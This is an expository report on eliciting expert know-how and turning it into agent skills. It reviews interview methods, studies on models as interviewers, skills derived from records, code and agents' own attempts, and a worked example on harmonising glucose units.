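Suppose an insurer wants a skill for screening home insurance claims. The interviewer asks an experienced claims handler when she sends a surveyor, and she says, "When something doesn't add up." The interviewer follows up by asking about the last time that happened.

She remembers a customer who said that a pipe had burst the day before. The interviewer asks what made her doubt this, and she says, "There were brown rings on the ceiling in the photos." Asked why the rings mattered, she explains that they form when plaster gets wet and dries out repeatedly, so the leak must have been going on for weeks. The interviewer asks what a new colleague would have done. "Paid it," she says. "The plumber's invoice was fine." The interviewer then changes the case and asks what she would have done if the customer had already claimed for a leak in the same room two years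 earlier. She says she would have expected old stains and paid the claim.

The interviewer now has a condition, an action and an exception:

- **Condition:** the customer claims for a sudden leak, but the photographs show brown rings.
- **Action:** send a surveyor before paying.
- **Exception:** pay without a survey if the company's records show an earlier leak in the same room.

When the interviewer reads this back, the claims handler spots a mistake. If the customer repainted the ceiling after the first leak, the old stains would no longer be visible, so the exception shouldn't apply. Similarly, MYCIN's builders made the program print its interpretation of each new rule because experts find it easier to correct a rule than to state one.

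An agent that can look at photographs could apply this rule. If the cue had been a smell of damp, someone would have had to visit the house. The rule rests on one person's account of one case, so the insurer should test it on other claims before relying on it.

### How far to trust the answers

A good interview produces a plausible account, but the account may still be wrong. In the experiment Polanyi cited, people who had learned to anticipate electric shocks named the wrong syllables when asked what had warned them. The claims handler may have become suspicious because of the customer's tone and only noticed the rings later.

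Militello summarises the evidence on reliability. In one study, people described the same incident in the same way three and five months after the first interview, although a mistaken memory can also be stable. Better evidence comes from nursing, where an independent group of nurses judged the findings of such interviews accurate, useful and specific.

Trainees seem to benefit as well. In 2008 Sullivan and colleagues knew of two randomised studies in surgery, and in both, teaching based on cognitive task analysis improved learning. But Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, point out that in earlier comparisons the courses based on interviews also differed in their instructional design, so it was unclear how much of the benefit came from the experts' extra knowledge.

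The critical decision method takes practice. Beginners struggle to find a suitable case, keep the story in order and ask the right question at the right time. For the US Navy, Militello led the development of three simpler techniques, which a team can use separately or together:

- The *task diagram* takes about 20 minutes. The practitioner divides a job into three to six steps and says which of them require difficult thinking.
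- The *knowledge audit* asks for short examples of particular kinds of expertise, such as spotting an anomaly, improvising or working around faulty equipment.
- The *simulation interview* gives the practitioner a prepared case to work through and then asks about each major decision. It avoids the problem of finding a good case and can be as simple as a description on paper.

Militello tested the interview techniques with 23 psychology graduate students who had no experience of cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, the students interviewed firefighters or naval electronic warfare technicians and turned what they learned into training materials. Raters judged the content to be relevant, accurate and mostly about thinking. This is encouraging for a company that wants its own staff to do the interviewing, although the ratings did not measure how much the students missed.

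The simulation interview looks particularly suitable for developing agent skills. Much of the work that companies give to agents already exists as files, so an interviewer can take an old case, remove the outcome and watch a practitioner work through it. Several practitioners can work on the same case, which makes their answers easier to compare.

### How many experts to interview

Choosing the right people to interview matters more than how many are interviewed. Klein and MacGregor warn that organisations may judge expertise by rank or years of service, which don't always reflect performance. The best people may also be too busy for a long interview or uncomfortable talking about their work, so the organisation may offer someone junior who is free. If there are records of results, the organisation should also use them to decide whom to interview.

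Chao and Salvendy (1994) studied how the share of procedural knowledge that researchers acquire depends on the number of experts they consult. A simple calculation shows why the number matters. If each expert mentions a given step with probability $p$, and they forget steps independently of one another, the share of steps that at least one of $n$ experts mentions is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The cricothyrotomy experts mentioned 27% of the decision steps while teaching. With $p = 0.27$, three experts would cover 61% of the steps and five would cover 79%. The real gains are probably smaller, because steps that become automatic for one expert are likely to do so for others. Prompting helps elicit those steps, but adding another unprompted expert may not.

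Sullivan and colleagues interviewed three surgeons because research in other fields suggested that two to five were enough, but they did not know whether this held for surgery. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more demanding method, agreed by two surgical societies. It typically involves interviewing more than 15 experts, and the interviews can stop when they no longer produce anything new. The purpose is to assess surgeons' competence, sometimes for certification, so the extra interviews are worthwhile. For an ordinary office skill, it seems reasonable to start with two or three people and use the same stopping rule.

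### When experts disagree

Experts may avoid contradicting one another in public, so it is better to interview them separately. The surgical societies then use a *Delphi process*, a series of anonymous or individual ratings with feedback between rounds. In their version, each expert rates every proposed step as mandatory, optional or prohibited, sees the group's results and comments, and rates the steps again. Campioni-Norman and colleagues recommend a threshold of 70% agreement. If the experts do not reach it within a fixed number of rounds, a steering committee decides.

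This suits conventions better than questions of fact, because some experts may change their ratings only after seeing that they are in the minority.

Before holding a vote, the interviewer should ask each side to describe a case. Suppose a second claims handler says that brown rings mean nothing. This colleague may mostly handle flats, where customers often don't know that a neighbour's bathroom has been leaking for weeks. Both handlers are then right about their own claims, and the rule needs another condition, but a vote would have discarded one of the two findings.

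### What it costs

Sullivan and colleagues cite a 1996 estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. Their own colonoscopy study took about 30 hours. The surgical societies allow far longer, eight to eleven months before anyone begins to write the assessment tool: one month for the initial task analysis, three to six for the interviews, one to analyse the transcripts and three for the Delphi process.

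Language models can now transcribe interviews, sort the answers and draft rules, so the 1996 figure probably overstates what the analysis would cost today. They save much less of the time practitioners spend answering questions and correcting drafts. That time is often scarcer, which is a reason to save long interviews for decisions that the agent gets wrong or where a mistake would have serious consequences.

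### Using a model as the interviewer

An organisation could even let a model conduct the interviews. The closest evidence comes from software development, where analysts interview customers to find out what they want.

*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as interviewers on 101 website projects. Each project began with a vague request, such as a site for searching stocks and generating reports, and had an average of about six unstated requirements. A language model played the customer and revealed a requirement only when the interviewer asked a relevant question. The interviewer could ask one question per turn, for up to 20 turns.

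The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of the unstated requirements, and the others found between 8% and 19%. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its turns and found 13%, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns and found 8%. No model found more than 1% of the requirements about visual style. When the models reasoned before each question, they asked useful questions sooner but did not reliably find more requirements.

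The same group then gave the interviewer a plan in *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). A model reads descriptions of other websites and builds a three-level map of what customers usually need to specify, for example interaction, then search, then sorting rules. During the interview, the system asks about the most relevant unexplored item and drops branches that the customer doesn't care about.

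With GPT-5.1 as the interviewer, coverage rose from 13% without the map to 41% with it, and to 69% once the system could also rank the items and drop branches. Six other models reached 55% to 68% with the full system. The best competing method, a prompt based on common interviewing mistakes, reached 52%. The full system covered 55% of style requirements, compared with 17% for that prompt.

Some of this improvement may be specific to the test. The researchers built the map from the training half of the same collection of website projects, and its top level used the same three categories (interaction, content and style) into which they had sorted the unstated requirements. Six students also tried the system, playing customers in two other scenarios. They rated its effectiveness at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the best alternative, but these ratings do not measure how much it uncovered.

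Newer models have replaced most of those in the two studies, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The map's effect is more informative, because seven quite different models all did well with it. A team that wants a model to interview practitioners should probably give it a plan, such as a list of steps to cover and the questions from the critical decision method.

Interviewing an expert is harder than the website task in one way. The simulated customer had a list of requirements and could give the right one when asked, but a surgeon may not be consciously aware of the step the interviewer wants to learn about. The interviewer then has to ask about the right topic and also help the surgeon reconstruct the decision, and neither study tested whether a model can do the second part. Interviewing an expert is easier in another way, because real practitioners often volunteer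 information and the simulated customer never did.

For now, it makes sense for a model to take many people through the routine interview steps, at times that suit them, and for a trained person to handle the difficult cases. The model can also compare the transcripts and suggest follow-up questions.

### Reasons to hold back, and consent

Practitioners may also have reasons not to tell an interviewer everything. Someone who is the only person able to do a job has more security and bargaining power than someone whose methods are in a shared folder. When the company wants to give those methods to an agent, the practitioner bears much of the risk and the employer gets most of the benefit. Practitioners may also be embarrassed about shortcuts that break the official rules.

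Deliberate omissions are hard to detect because honest ones are common. The colonoscopy surgeons had agreed to help and knew researchers were recording them, but still left out more than half of the decisions. A manager who finds a gap in an interview therefore has little reason to suspect bad faith. Interviewing several people makes it more likely that someone will supply the missing step, unless they all have the same reason to leave it out.

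Speaking frankly is riskier for practitioners in a critical decision method interview, because the interviewer deliberately asks about mistakes and departures from procedure. Practitioners are unlikely to be frank if a recording could reach the person who decides on their promotion. The interviewer could keep the recordings and give the company only the resulting rules, with names and identifying details removed. Whoever maintains the skill may later need to ask where a rule came from, so the interviewer could keep a confidential record of who supplied each rule and pass questions on to them.

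Sullivan and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board and consent from the surgeons and patients. A company interviewing its own employees may have no such board, and employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their manager. At a minimum, they should know before the interview that the company intends to build a skill for an agent, since someone who agreed to help train new colleagues has not necessarily agreed to help automate the job. They should also know who will hear the recording, whether they can correct the result, and what the company expects to happen to their work.

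The company can offer practitioners a better deal by paying for their time, crediting them and giving them authority over later changes to the skill. A promise of job security would address their larger worry, but only if they have reason to believe it. The interviewer should also protect clients and patients who appear in the cases by removing their personal details before the transcript goes to a model or into a skill's reference files.

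## Deriving procedures from records, past decisions and agents' own attempts

Interviews depend on what practitioners can explain and have time for. Many of their decisions are already on file, and someone can try to infer a procedure from those decisions alone. Psychologists did this long before language models existed. Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to clinicians' readings of personality tests, and the formulas were more accurate than nearly all of those clinicians.

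### Why a copy can beat the original

Suppose a credit controller at a wholesaler rates how likely each customer is to pay late. Without realising it, she adds one point for every late payment in the past year and two points for an unusually large order. Customer A has three late payments and a normal order, so A scores 3. Customer B has two late payments and a large order, so B scores 4. But her mood and the file she has just closed also affect her ratings. One afternoon she gives A a 5 and B a 3, wrongly ranking A as more likely to pay late.

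A formula fitted to several hundred of her ratings would recover roughly her two weights. The stray points raise a rating about as often as they lower it and are unrelated to late payments or order size, so they mostly cancel out. The formula then scores A at 3 and B at 4 every time. If her weights are roughly right, it will be more accurate than she is, even though it was derived entirely from her ratings.

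The size of the improvement depends on how inconsistent she is. Call her rating $J$, and split it into the part her usual policy explains, $P$, and a random remainder. If the remainder is unrelated to the policy and to what customers actually do, then

$$r_J = r_P\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(P)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)}}$$

where $r_J$ is the correlation between her ratings and late payment, and $r_P$ is the correlation between her policy and late payment. If $r_P$ is 0.50 and the policy explains 80% of the variation in her ratings, $r_J$ is only about 0.45.

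The remainder isn't always random. She may have given A two extra points because she had heard that its warehouse had flooded, and the formula would leave out the most useful thing she knew. It would also copy her mistakes, so if large orders are no riskier than small ones, it will still penalise them.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes compared several kinds of formula on Goldberg's data and other data sets in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Goldberg's clinicians had an average correlation of 0.28 with the correct diagnosis, and formulas fitted to their judgments reached 0.31. But formulas with random weights of the correct sign reached 0.30, and weighting every cue equally produced 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from applying sensible weights consistently, with very little due to the clinicians' particular weights.

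The same doubt applies to a skill derived from an expert's records. It may improve an agent's work because it carries the expert's know-how, or because any sensible procedure would have helped. Only a comparison with a generic procedure can distinguish these explanations.

### Guidance from tutoring conversations

Goldberg's method needs cues that are already numbers, but a language model can read transcripts and write its conclusions as instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Minnesota on mathematics tutoring.

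The conversations came from the 700 that Wang, Zhang and colleagues had collected for *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (2024). Each ends with a mistake by a pupil in the first five grades and a novice tutor's reply. Expert teachers then wrote what they would have said. In one, a pupil said that Mike had ten cookies left after eating three of his four. The novice praised the attempt, awarded a point and moved on. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

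Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis, which produced a three-step framework: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind the strategy. Each step has a menu of options, such as "careless" for the error or "provide a hint" for the strategy.

Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 of the conversations, the most that would fit in its context window. They included the novice's and the expert's reply to each mistake and asked the model to extract the expert's thinking as a series of decisions. It produced eight steps, which start with identifying the mistake and acknowledging the pupil's effort and finish with checking understanding and offering encouragement. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write guidance without any of the conversations, and a version based on the conversations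 with exactly three steps.

In the first study, GPT-4o used each kind of guidance to reply to the mistakes in 122 new conversations. It then graded the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. In the second, 456 people who had never tutored mathematics each read one version of the guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. The study used GPT-4o's grades for usefulness and caring to measure the gap between each novice's reply and an expert's reply to the same mistake.

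| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: remaining gap to experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, in three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, from conversations, in any number of steps | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The eight-step guidance beat the interview framework by 0.246 points for the model's replies and 0.517 points for the novices' replies. Forcing GPT-4o to use three steps made the guidance worse, mainly for the novices. Cho and colleagues think the results support Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell.

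The separate grades suggest that the eight-step guidance helped mainly by making replies more caring. In the first study, it raised caring by 0.448 points over the interview framework and usefulness by only 0.170, which could be due to chance. Among novices, it raised caring by 0.818 points, again with no significant difference in usefulness. In the second of the eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the pupil's effort, whereas the interview framework includes encouragement only as one item in a long list of options. About 60% of the novices' replies with the eight-step guidance opened with something like "Good try", compared with about 40% with the guidance that GPT-4o wrote without conversations.

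An expert tutor could surely have mentioned praising a child's effort if asked how to advise a beginner. But the interviews produced a scheme for classifying tutors' decisions, not advice, so the comparison is partly between two styles of writing. It still shows that a good description of expert work can make poor instructions.

Cho and colleagues also ran the comparison needed in light of Dawes's result, by having GPT-4o use two general tip sheets from American college websites on correcting students. Overall, neither was significantly worse than the eight-step guidance. The tip sheets did at least as well on caring, but scored 0.40 and 0.60 points lower on usefulness. So generic advice can produce caring responses, but the conversations seem to have added something about teaching mathematics.

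That addition may be smaller with better models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did all the work, guidance from conversations again beat the interview framework, but it was not significantly better than guidance the same models wrote without seeing any conversations. Public writing covers primary-school mathematics thoroughly, so a company's own records might teach a model more, but the study doesn't test that. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, did no better with any of the guidance than without it.

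GPT-4o wrote the guidance and the first study's replies, and it did all the grading. To check the grades, eight experienced tutors rated 40 replies. Their rankings correlated 0.79 with GPT-4o's for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which matters more for learning. Grok, a model from another company, gave a similar pattern of grades. Nobody measured whether pupils learned anything.

Guidance derived from one to three conversations was unstable and no better than the experts' own replies. Quality improved with more conversations and then levelled off, so it makes sense for a team with thousands of support chats to start with a modest sample before cleaning up the whole archive. The sample would ideally pair good and bad responses to the same situation, as this study's did, because the difference between them shows what the expert added.

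### Skills from an expert's public work

A company might want an agent that works like an expert who has left a large public record. *MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) describes an open-source tool that builds a skill given only a person's name. It searches for essays, talks, interviews and other material, keeps up to 25 sources by default, and has a model extract principles, heuristics and quotations. It then merges recurring ideas and ranks them by how many sources contain them. Eight logged builds took about seven minutes each.

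The ranking favours what an expert repeats in public, which may not be what guides their work. Two sources may also be copies of the same talk.

Mimeo compares every longer quotation with the saved text of its source and deletes those that don't match closely enough. In the eight builds, this removed 41 of 311 passages. When Kassis rebuilt three skills with the check off, two of the 36 quotations in the finished files were invented sentences attributed to living people. With the check on, none of the 34 quotations was invented, but one was credited to the wrong source. A match shows that the words appear in a document, but not who said them or whether they support the principle the model drew from them.

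The experiments used skills for four well-known AI researchers: Andrej Karpathy, Richard Sutton, Kaiming He and Jeff Dean. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 was given the mimeo file, a short instruction naming the expert, a profile a model had written from memory, or none of these. Kassis separates three things such a file might achieve.

**Access to knowledge** means that the agent can report what the expert has said. Kassis wrote 20 questions about statements that each appeared in a single source. The agent answered all 20 with the mimeo file, and never more than ten without access to the sources. The perfect score means little, because the questions came from the same material as the file. With results from a plain keyword search over the saved pages instead of the file, the agent answered 15 to 17, depending on which model graded the answers. With only 20 questions, the gap between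 the file and the search could be chance. Access to the sources clearly helped, but turning them into a skill may have added nothing.

Writing a profile without sources did some harm. The plain agent declined to answer these questions when it didn't know the answer. With the short instruction or the profile from memory, the agent attributed a wrong position to the expert on between one and four of the 20 questions. It made no such errors with the mimeo file.

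**A recognisable persona** means a reader can tell whose file the agent has loaded. On short requests for advice, such as how to set up a hiring process, AI judges picked the right expert out of four for 63% to 92% of the answers written with mimeo files, compared with 25% for guessing. Answers written with the profiles from memory were recognised at least as often, so an agent can sound like a famous expert without any research. Adding about 7,000 characters of background material to each request lowered recognition by 18 to 23 percentage points. On engineering tasks that came with their own materials, recognition fell to about the level of guessing.

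**Transfer of judgment** means that the agent decides as the expert would, which is usually what a company would be paying for. Kassis tried to measure this in two ways. The first used four engineering tasks containing 21 planted problems in total. The agent found 94% to 97% of them under every condition, including with no file. The second used 16 new situations in which one of the expert's principles pointed to a particular choice. The agent made that choice for the right reason in 94% to 100% of cases, again under every condition.

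Both tests had hit a ceiling. In one situation, the agent had to choose between further tuning a failing 100-layer neural network and adopting the redesign Kaiming He is known for. Claude already treated the redesign as ordinary good practice, so no file could improve its answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a skill can transfer judgment.

Kassis suggests testing on decisions where the expert's documented view differs from what the model would do anyway. A company could build such a test from its own files by running the agent without a skill on old cases, keeping those where the practitioner decided differently and the result proved them right, and then counting how many a skill corrects. Asking an AI judge whether the answers sound like the practitioner is a poor substitute. When four judges compared the same pairs of answers this way, two significantly favoured answers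 based on a stereotype of the expert and the other two found no difference.

The experts whose work mimeo summarises have not approved their profiles and cannot correct or remove them. Kassis calls this an unresolved defect. A profile may also preserve an opinion that the expert has since dropped.

### Recording cases so that someone can learn from them

Ordinary work records have their own gaps, and analysis cannot recover details that nobody wrote down. A repair log may show that an engineer changed a bearing, but not the noise that led the engineer to it or the two parts that turned out to be fine.

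*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report by Shanghai Kupas Technology and Tongji University on the company's commercial platform, proposes a six-part case record. The platform fills in the record from existing files and goes back to the practitioner when something important is missing. The table shows the six parts for a practitioner in the report who mediates workplace injury disputes.

| Part | In the mediator's case | What the record keeps apart |
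|---|---|---|
| Context | An injured construction worker asks for mediation over compensation | Conditions in this case and conditions for reusing the lesson |
| Cues | Findings on responsibility, medical records, proof of employment, insurance documents | What someone observed and what someone reported or inferred |
| Judgment | How work-injury benefits relate to payments from a third party | The practitioner's reasons and a model's guess at them |
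| Action | Calculate the compensation, explain the policy, negotiate, review the agreement | Planned, attempted and completed steps |
| Boundaries | A mediator cannot replace a court and must refer unresolved disputes | Firm requirements and personal preferences |
| Outcome | An agreement, or a record of the open issues and the referral | Expected, reported and independently verified results |

The right-hand column is probably the most valuable part of the design. A model that reads a finished case can easily produce a reason for each step, and unless the record labels that reason as the model's own, later readers will assume it was the practitioner's. The record also keeps failed actions that preceded a successful one, because they show what changed the practitioner's mind.

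The platform stores cases separately from the rules that it draws from them, so a reviewer can withdraw a bad rule and still have the evidence. It also gives a precise definition of a faithful rule. Suppose rule $r$ has prerequisites $P_r$ and exceptions $E_r$. The rule covers the situations

$$D(r) = \{x : P_r(x) \text{ is true and } E_r(x) \text{ is false}\}$$

If $r_s$ is the rule in the source and $r_e$ is the version the model extracted, then $D(r_e) \setminus D(r_s)$ contains the situations the extraction added, and $D(r_s) \setminus D(r_e)$ contains those it lost. Both sets should be empty. The report's example is a rule that, during initial intake, staff should ask for verification before assigning a cause, unless a separate emergency procedure applies. If a summary leaves out the exception, the rule also covers emergencies. A reviewer can't list every situation a prose rule covers,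 but can ask which cases each extracted rule has gained or lost.

Under the same definition, two rules conflict only if they require incompatible actions in a situation that both cover. If one applies to emergencies and the other to everything else, the platform keeps both. If they do conflict, the platform holds them back for a person to decide.

The company's evaluation covered 20 of the platform's users and 177 questions from fields such as accounting, health care and flood response. A model without the users' material scored 70.63 out of 100. It scored 79.75 when it could search their original files and 89.58 with the platform's rules and skills. The full system scored higher than the file-search version for every user, but took 57 seconds per answer instead of 34.

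These are the vendor's own figures, and an AI judge did all the scoring. The comparison with plain search is fair because both versions drew on the same material, but it tests the whole platform at once, so it doesn't show how much the six-part record contributes. One of the seven grading criteria was appropriate use of tools and skills, which favours a system that has skills. Without that criterion, the gap is still about 9.3 points. An AI judge may also score structured answers with extra files higher just for their presentation, and no practitioners graded the answers to rule this out.

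The platform's output needed more human review than it had received. The platform produced 167 rules, skills and other entries from two interview files that the mediator supplied. Across eight users, its automated review had processed 818 candidate entries, and people had finished verifying nine of them. Reading 167 statements carefully would take a practitioner a long time, so a team might do better to extract fewer.

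### Practising on existing code

A software company's code is an unusually complete record of its engineers' decisions, but it often doesn't state the conventions behind them. *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to write a function that sets up a search-and-answer system. The agent's code ran without errors but failed every test because it broke two conventions that the project had never written down.

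The first convention concerned *embedding*, which turns a passage of text into a list of numbers so that a program can search by meaning. Elsewhere in the project, the code wrapped each user's question in a standard template before embedding it. Stored passages needed the same template so that their numbers could be compared with those for the questions, but the agent embedded the passages without it. The second convention was that any new connection to a language model had to go into a shared register. The agent passed the connection directly to the component it was building. This worked for that component, but later stages of the system found nothing in the register and switched to a default model without warning.

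Reading more of the code did little to solve the problem. An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19% of the tasks on a benchmark of specialised programming. Giving it all the existing code that the correct solution depended on raised this to about 23%, and adding its own summaries of that code raised it only to about 24%. The agent didn't look for missing information because it had no sign that any was missing.

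PRAXIS makes the agent practise instead, in five steps:

1. It picks functions that contain business rules or have many connections to the rest of the code, and removes their contents, leaving only the name, inputs and description.
2. The agent writes its own version of each function.
3. The system runs both versions on the same inputs and shows the agent where the results differ. The agent has up to three rounds to correct its version.
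4. If differences remain, the agent sees the original. It then writes down what it had misunderstood, as a note with a trigger, a convention, the evidence and a confidence score.
5. The system attaches each note to the relevant function and to connected functions that it affects. When the agent later opens one of them during real work, the note appears automatically.

With these notes, the agent solved 42 of 131 tasks (32.06%). When it drew the notes directly from reading the code, without practice, it solved 36 (27.48%), the same score as the best competing system. The advantage of practice was therefore only six tasks. The gain from PRAXIS also varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 rose from 16% to 43%, while Qwen3.6-Plus rose only from 26% to 27%.

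Two engineers rated 75 of the notes, giving them an average of 4.3 out of 5 for truthfulness and 3.6 for how well the evidence could be traced. About a third of the notes were business rules, and most of the rest described how to call other parts of the code, what those parts assumed about their inputs, or how to handle errors.

Jiang and colleagues call these conventions tacit knowledge. Collins would call them relational tacit knowledge, because a colleague could have explained either one in a sentence if anyone had known to ask. The practice sessions reveal what to ask. They also use the existing code as the standard of correctness, so an old bug would end up in the notes as a convention, much as Goldberg's formulas preserved a clinician's mistaken weights. Someone who knows the project should read the notes before agents rely on them.

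The idea could work outside software where past cases have clear results. An insurer could hide the decisions in its closed claims, have an agent decide each one, and ask for a note wherever it differed from the claims handler. These differences would be harder to interpret than those in software because a claims handler, unlike a function, may have decided a similar case differently the week before.

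### Skills that agents write from their own attempts

PRAXIS could compare each attempt with a working original. Agents can also try to write skills from their own attempts without such an original, which appeals to companies because it needs neither experts nor archives. According to Zhou and colleagues, learning from agents' past runs is now the most heavily studied way of acquiring skills.

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, compared four methods of producing skills for 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms, planning schedules and fixing security bugs. They picked tasks that an agent usually failed without a skill but could complete with one written by a person. Each method used the task's instructions and one example to produce a skill. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used the skill on several versions of the task, and a program checked the results. The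 table shows the average across the six models that wrote the skills.

| Source of the skill | What the writer had to learn from | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | – | 10.2% |
| One-shot | The instructions and one example | 30.4% |
| Self feedback | A review of its own attempt | 31.1% |
| Teacher feedback | Answers from a teacher who could see the human-written skill | 27.5% |
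| Skill Creator | A structured drafting process with automated checks | 27.3% |
| People | Their own knowledge of the task | 74.5% |

The best single combination was the one-shot method with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 38.8%. The share of the gap that it closed is

$$\frac{38.83 - 10.17}{74.50 - 10.17} \approx 0.446$$

or about 45%, as Zhong and colleagues put it. That figure picks out the most successful of 24 pairings. The best method on average, self feedback, closed about a third of the gap. Even this is more encouraging than the result from SkillsBench, a related benchmark on which skills that agents wrote in one pass brought no average benefit.

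The score for human-written skills is also inflated, because a task qualified only if its human-written skill worked at least once on every version of the task. Newer models may write better skills than the six tested, although the stronger models among those six did not reliably write better ones.

On average, the generated skills contained only 37% to 41% of the key points in the reference material, compared with 93% for the human-written skills. They worked about as well on new versions of the task as on the original, so they did not simply reproduce the one example they were generated from. They consisted almost entirely of prose, while about a third of the human-written skills included scripts.

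Self-feedback raised the success rate from zero to 54% on productivity tasks such as completing forms, but lowered it from 17% to 4% on a small group of other tasks, including sorting a folder of messy files. An agent given a confident but wrong procedure can do worse than one left to work the task out itself.

Zhong and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise its skills for the productivity tasks over four rounds, using either self feedback or teacher feedback. With self feedback, success rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. The skills covered no more of the key points than before, and the agent strayed further from the correct sequence of steps. With teacher feedback, the skills covered more of the key points, and success rose through the fourth round.

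The difference makes sense. An agent that reviews its own attempt can notice an error message or a wasted step, but if it doesn't know that a court requires a particular date format, it won't find out by rereading or revising the attempt. PRAXIS gave its agent new information through differing test results, and the tutoring study did so by placing the expert's reply beside the novice's.

But the evidence that the teacher helps comes from one group of tasks and one model. In the main comparison, where the teacher had at most two rounds, the method with a teacher did slightly worse than self feedback. One reason may be that the teacher's answers led to more skills, and the agent ignored about 40% of them. The teacher could also consult a finished human-written skill, which a company presumably wouldn't have if it were asking an agent to write one.

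In practice, the teacher would be someone who does the job, or a record of how earlier cases turned out. A practitioner who sees where the agent went wrong has a specific case to react to, as in a critical decision interview, and may remember a step that no one thought to ask about. The agent should bring its failures to the practitioner after one or two attempts, before it rewrites the skill several times on its own.

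## Writing the skill

A practitioner's rule of thumb is usually too short for an agent to act on safely. Someone has to decide when the rule applies, what information the agent needs, how much freedom it has and when it should stop. These decisions matter, for example, when an agent harmonises laboratory results (converts them to common units), because the obvious rule is right for some results and dangerous for others.

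### From an expert's remark to a poor first draft

Suppose a group of hospitals wants an agent to merge blood test results from all its sites into one list, which the diabetes team reads the same day. Some laboratories report glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and others in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Osher and Kost (2026), in *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results*, use this conversion:

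$$\text{mmol/L} = \text{mg/dL} \times 0.05551$$

The units on the records are unreliable. In *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026) found that only 73.1% of 6.34 billion results from patients with cancer had the preferred unit for the test. The rest had another unit, a wrong one or none.

The group's senior biochemist explains how he spots a wrong label: "If it says 5.4 mg/dL, it's mmol. Nobody walks around with a glucose of 5.4. You just look at whether the number makes sense." He is almost certainly right, since 5.4 mmol/L is a healthy 97 mg/dL. A colleague writes this down:

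```markdown
---
name: lab-helper
description: Helps with lab data
---
Convert all lab results to standard units. If a result is outside
the normal range, the unit is probably wrong, so correct it. Use
your judgement for unusual results.
```

The draft works for 5.4 mg/dL, but the next result might be 44 mmol/L. If the label is right, the patient's glucose is about 793 mg/dL, which suggests a hyperglycaemic crisis. *Hyperglycaemic crises in adults with diabetes* (Umpierrez, Davis and colleagues, 2024) cites a US study in which 5% of patients admitted with one form of this emergency died in hospital. If the unit should be mg/dL, the patient's glucose is dangerously low. Both readings are critical by the standards of the US hospitals that listed limits for urgent notification of bedside glucose results, where Osher and Kost found median lower and upper limits of 50 and 450 mg/dL. The two readings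 also call for opposite treatments, because insulin would help a patient at 793 mg/dL but could kill one at 44 mg/dL.

A third possibility is that the glucose of 44 could be 4.4 mmol/L missing its decimal point, or about 79 mg/dL, in which case the patient would be fine. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* (Singer, Vintilescu and colleagues, 2026) interpreted a glucose of 45 this way during data cleaning, as 4.5 mmol/L, or 81 mg/dL.

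No range rule can settle this. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson treat glucose as reasonable from 40 to 400 mg/dL, and when two corrections both fit, they choose the one closer to the test's median. This rule would always choose 44 mg/dL over 793. That may be acceptable in a research dataset with billions of records, and they say their method is not meant for bedside decisions. Their method raised the share of results with the correct unit to 99.7%, but they count a unit as correct if it matches their own table, so a real emergency relabelled as a low reading would count as a success.

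### When the skill applies and what it needs

The skill's author first chooses how widely it should apply. A broad skill is useful more often, but its rules may be wrong for some of the cases it covers. The biochemist's remark, for example, is about blood. In spinal fluid, a glucose of 5.4 mg/dL can be real and a sign of bacterial meningitis, so a skill that "corrected" the unit would hide the diagnosis. An interviewer could find this exception by asking whether the biochemist would still change the unit if the sample were not blood.

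How to handle a doubtful result also depends on the purpose. A research team can leave it out, as Singer and colleagues did when they repeated their analyses without the values they had converted, but a doctor reading today's list needs to know that it exists.

These limits belong in the description, which Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* recommends writing in the third person. If they appear only in the main text, they come too late to keep the agent from opening the wrong skill, though they may still stop it from going further.

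The author also has to choose between one skill and several. For blood tests, one skill with a table of tests makes more sense than a skill for each test. Separate skills would repeat the same steps dozens of times, and someone correcting a mistake in one copy could miss the others. A sample skill from Anthropic for company data is organized similarly, with a short main file and separate reference files for finance, sales and other departments. The main file should link directly to each reference file, because Claude may read only the beginning of a file it reaches through another reference file. A separate skill is worthwhile when the steps or the stopping conditions differ, as they do for research datasets.

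Next, the author should say for each input whether the agent may infer it if it is missing. Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements*, pooled records from 55 institutions. Where an institution gave no units for a test, they compared the spread of its values with the other institutions' and filled in the unit for 78% of the records without one. This is reasonable for thousands of results from one source, but a single value of 44 has no spread to compare. For the same-day list, the agent should refer a missing unit to a person.

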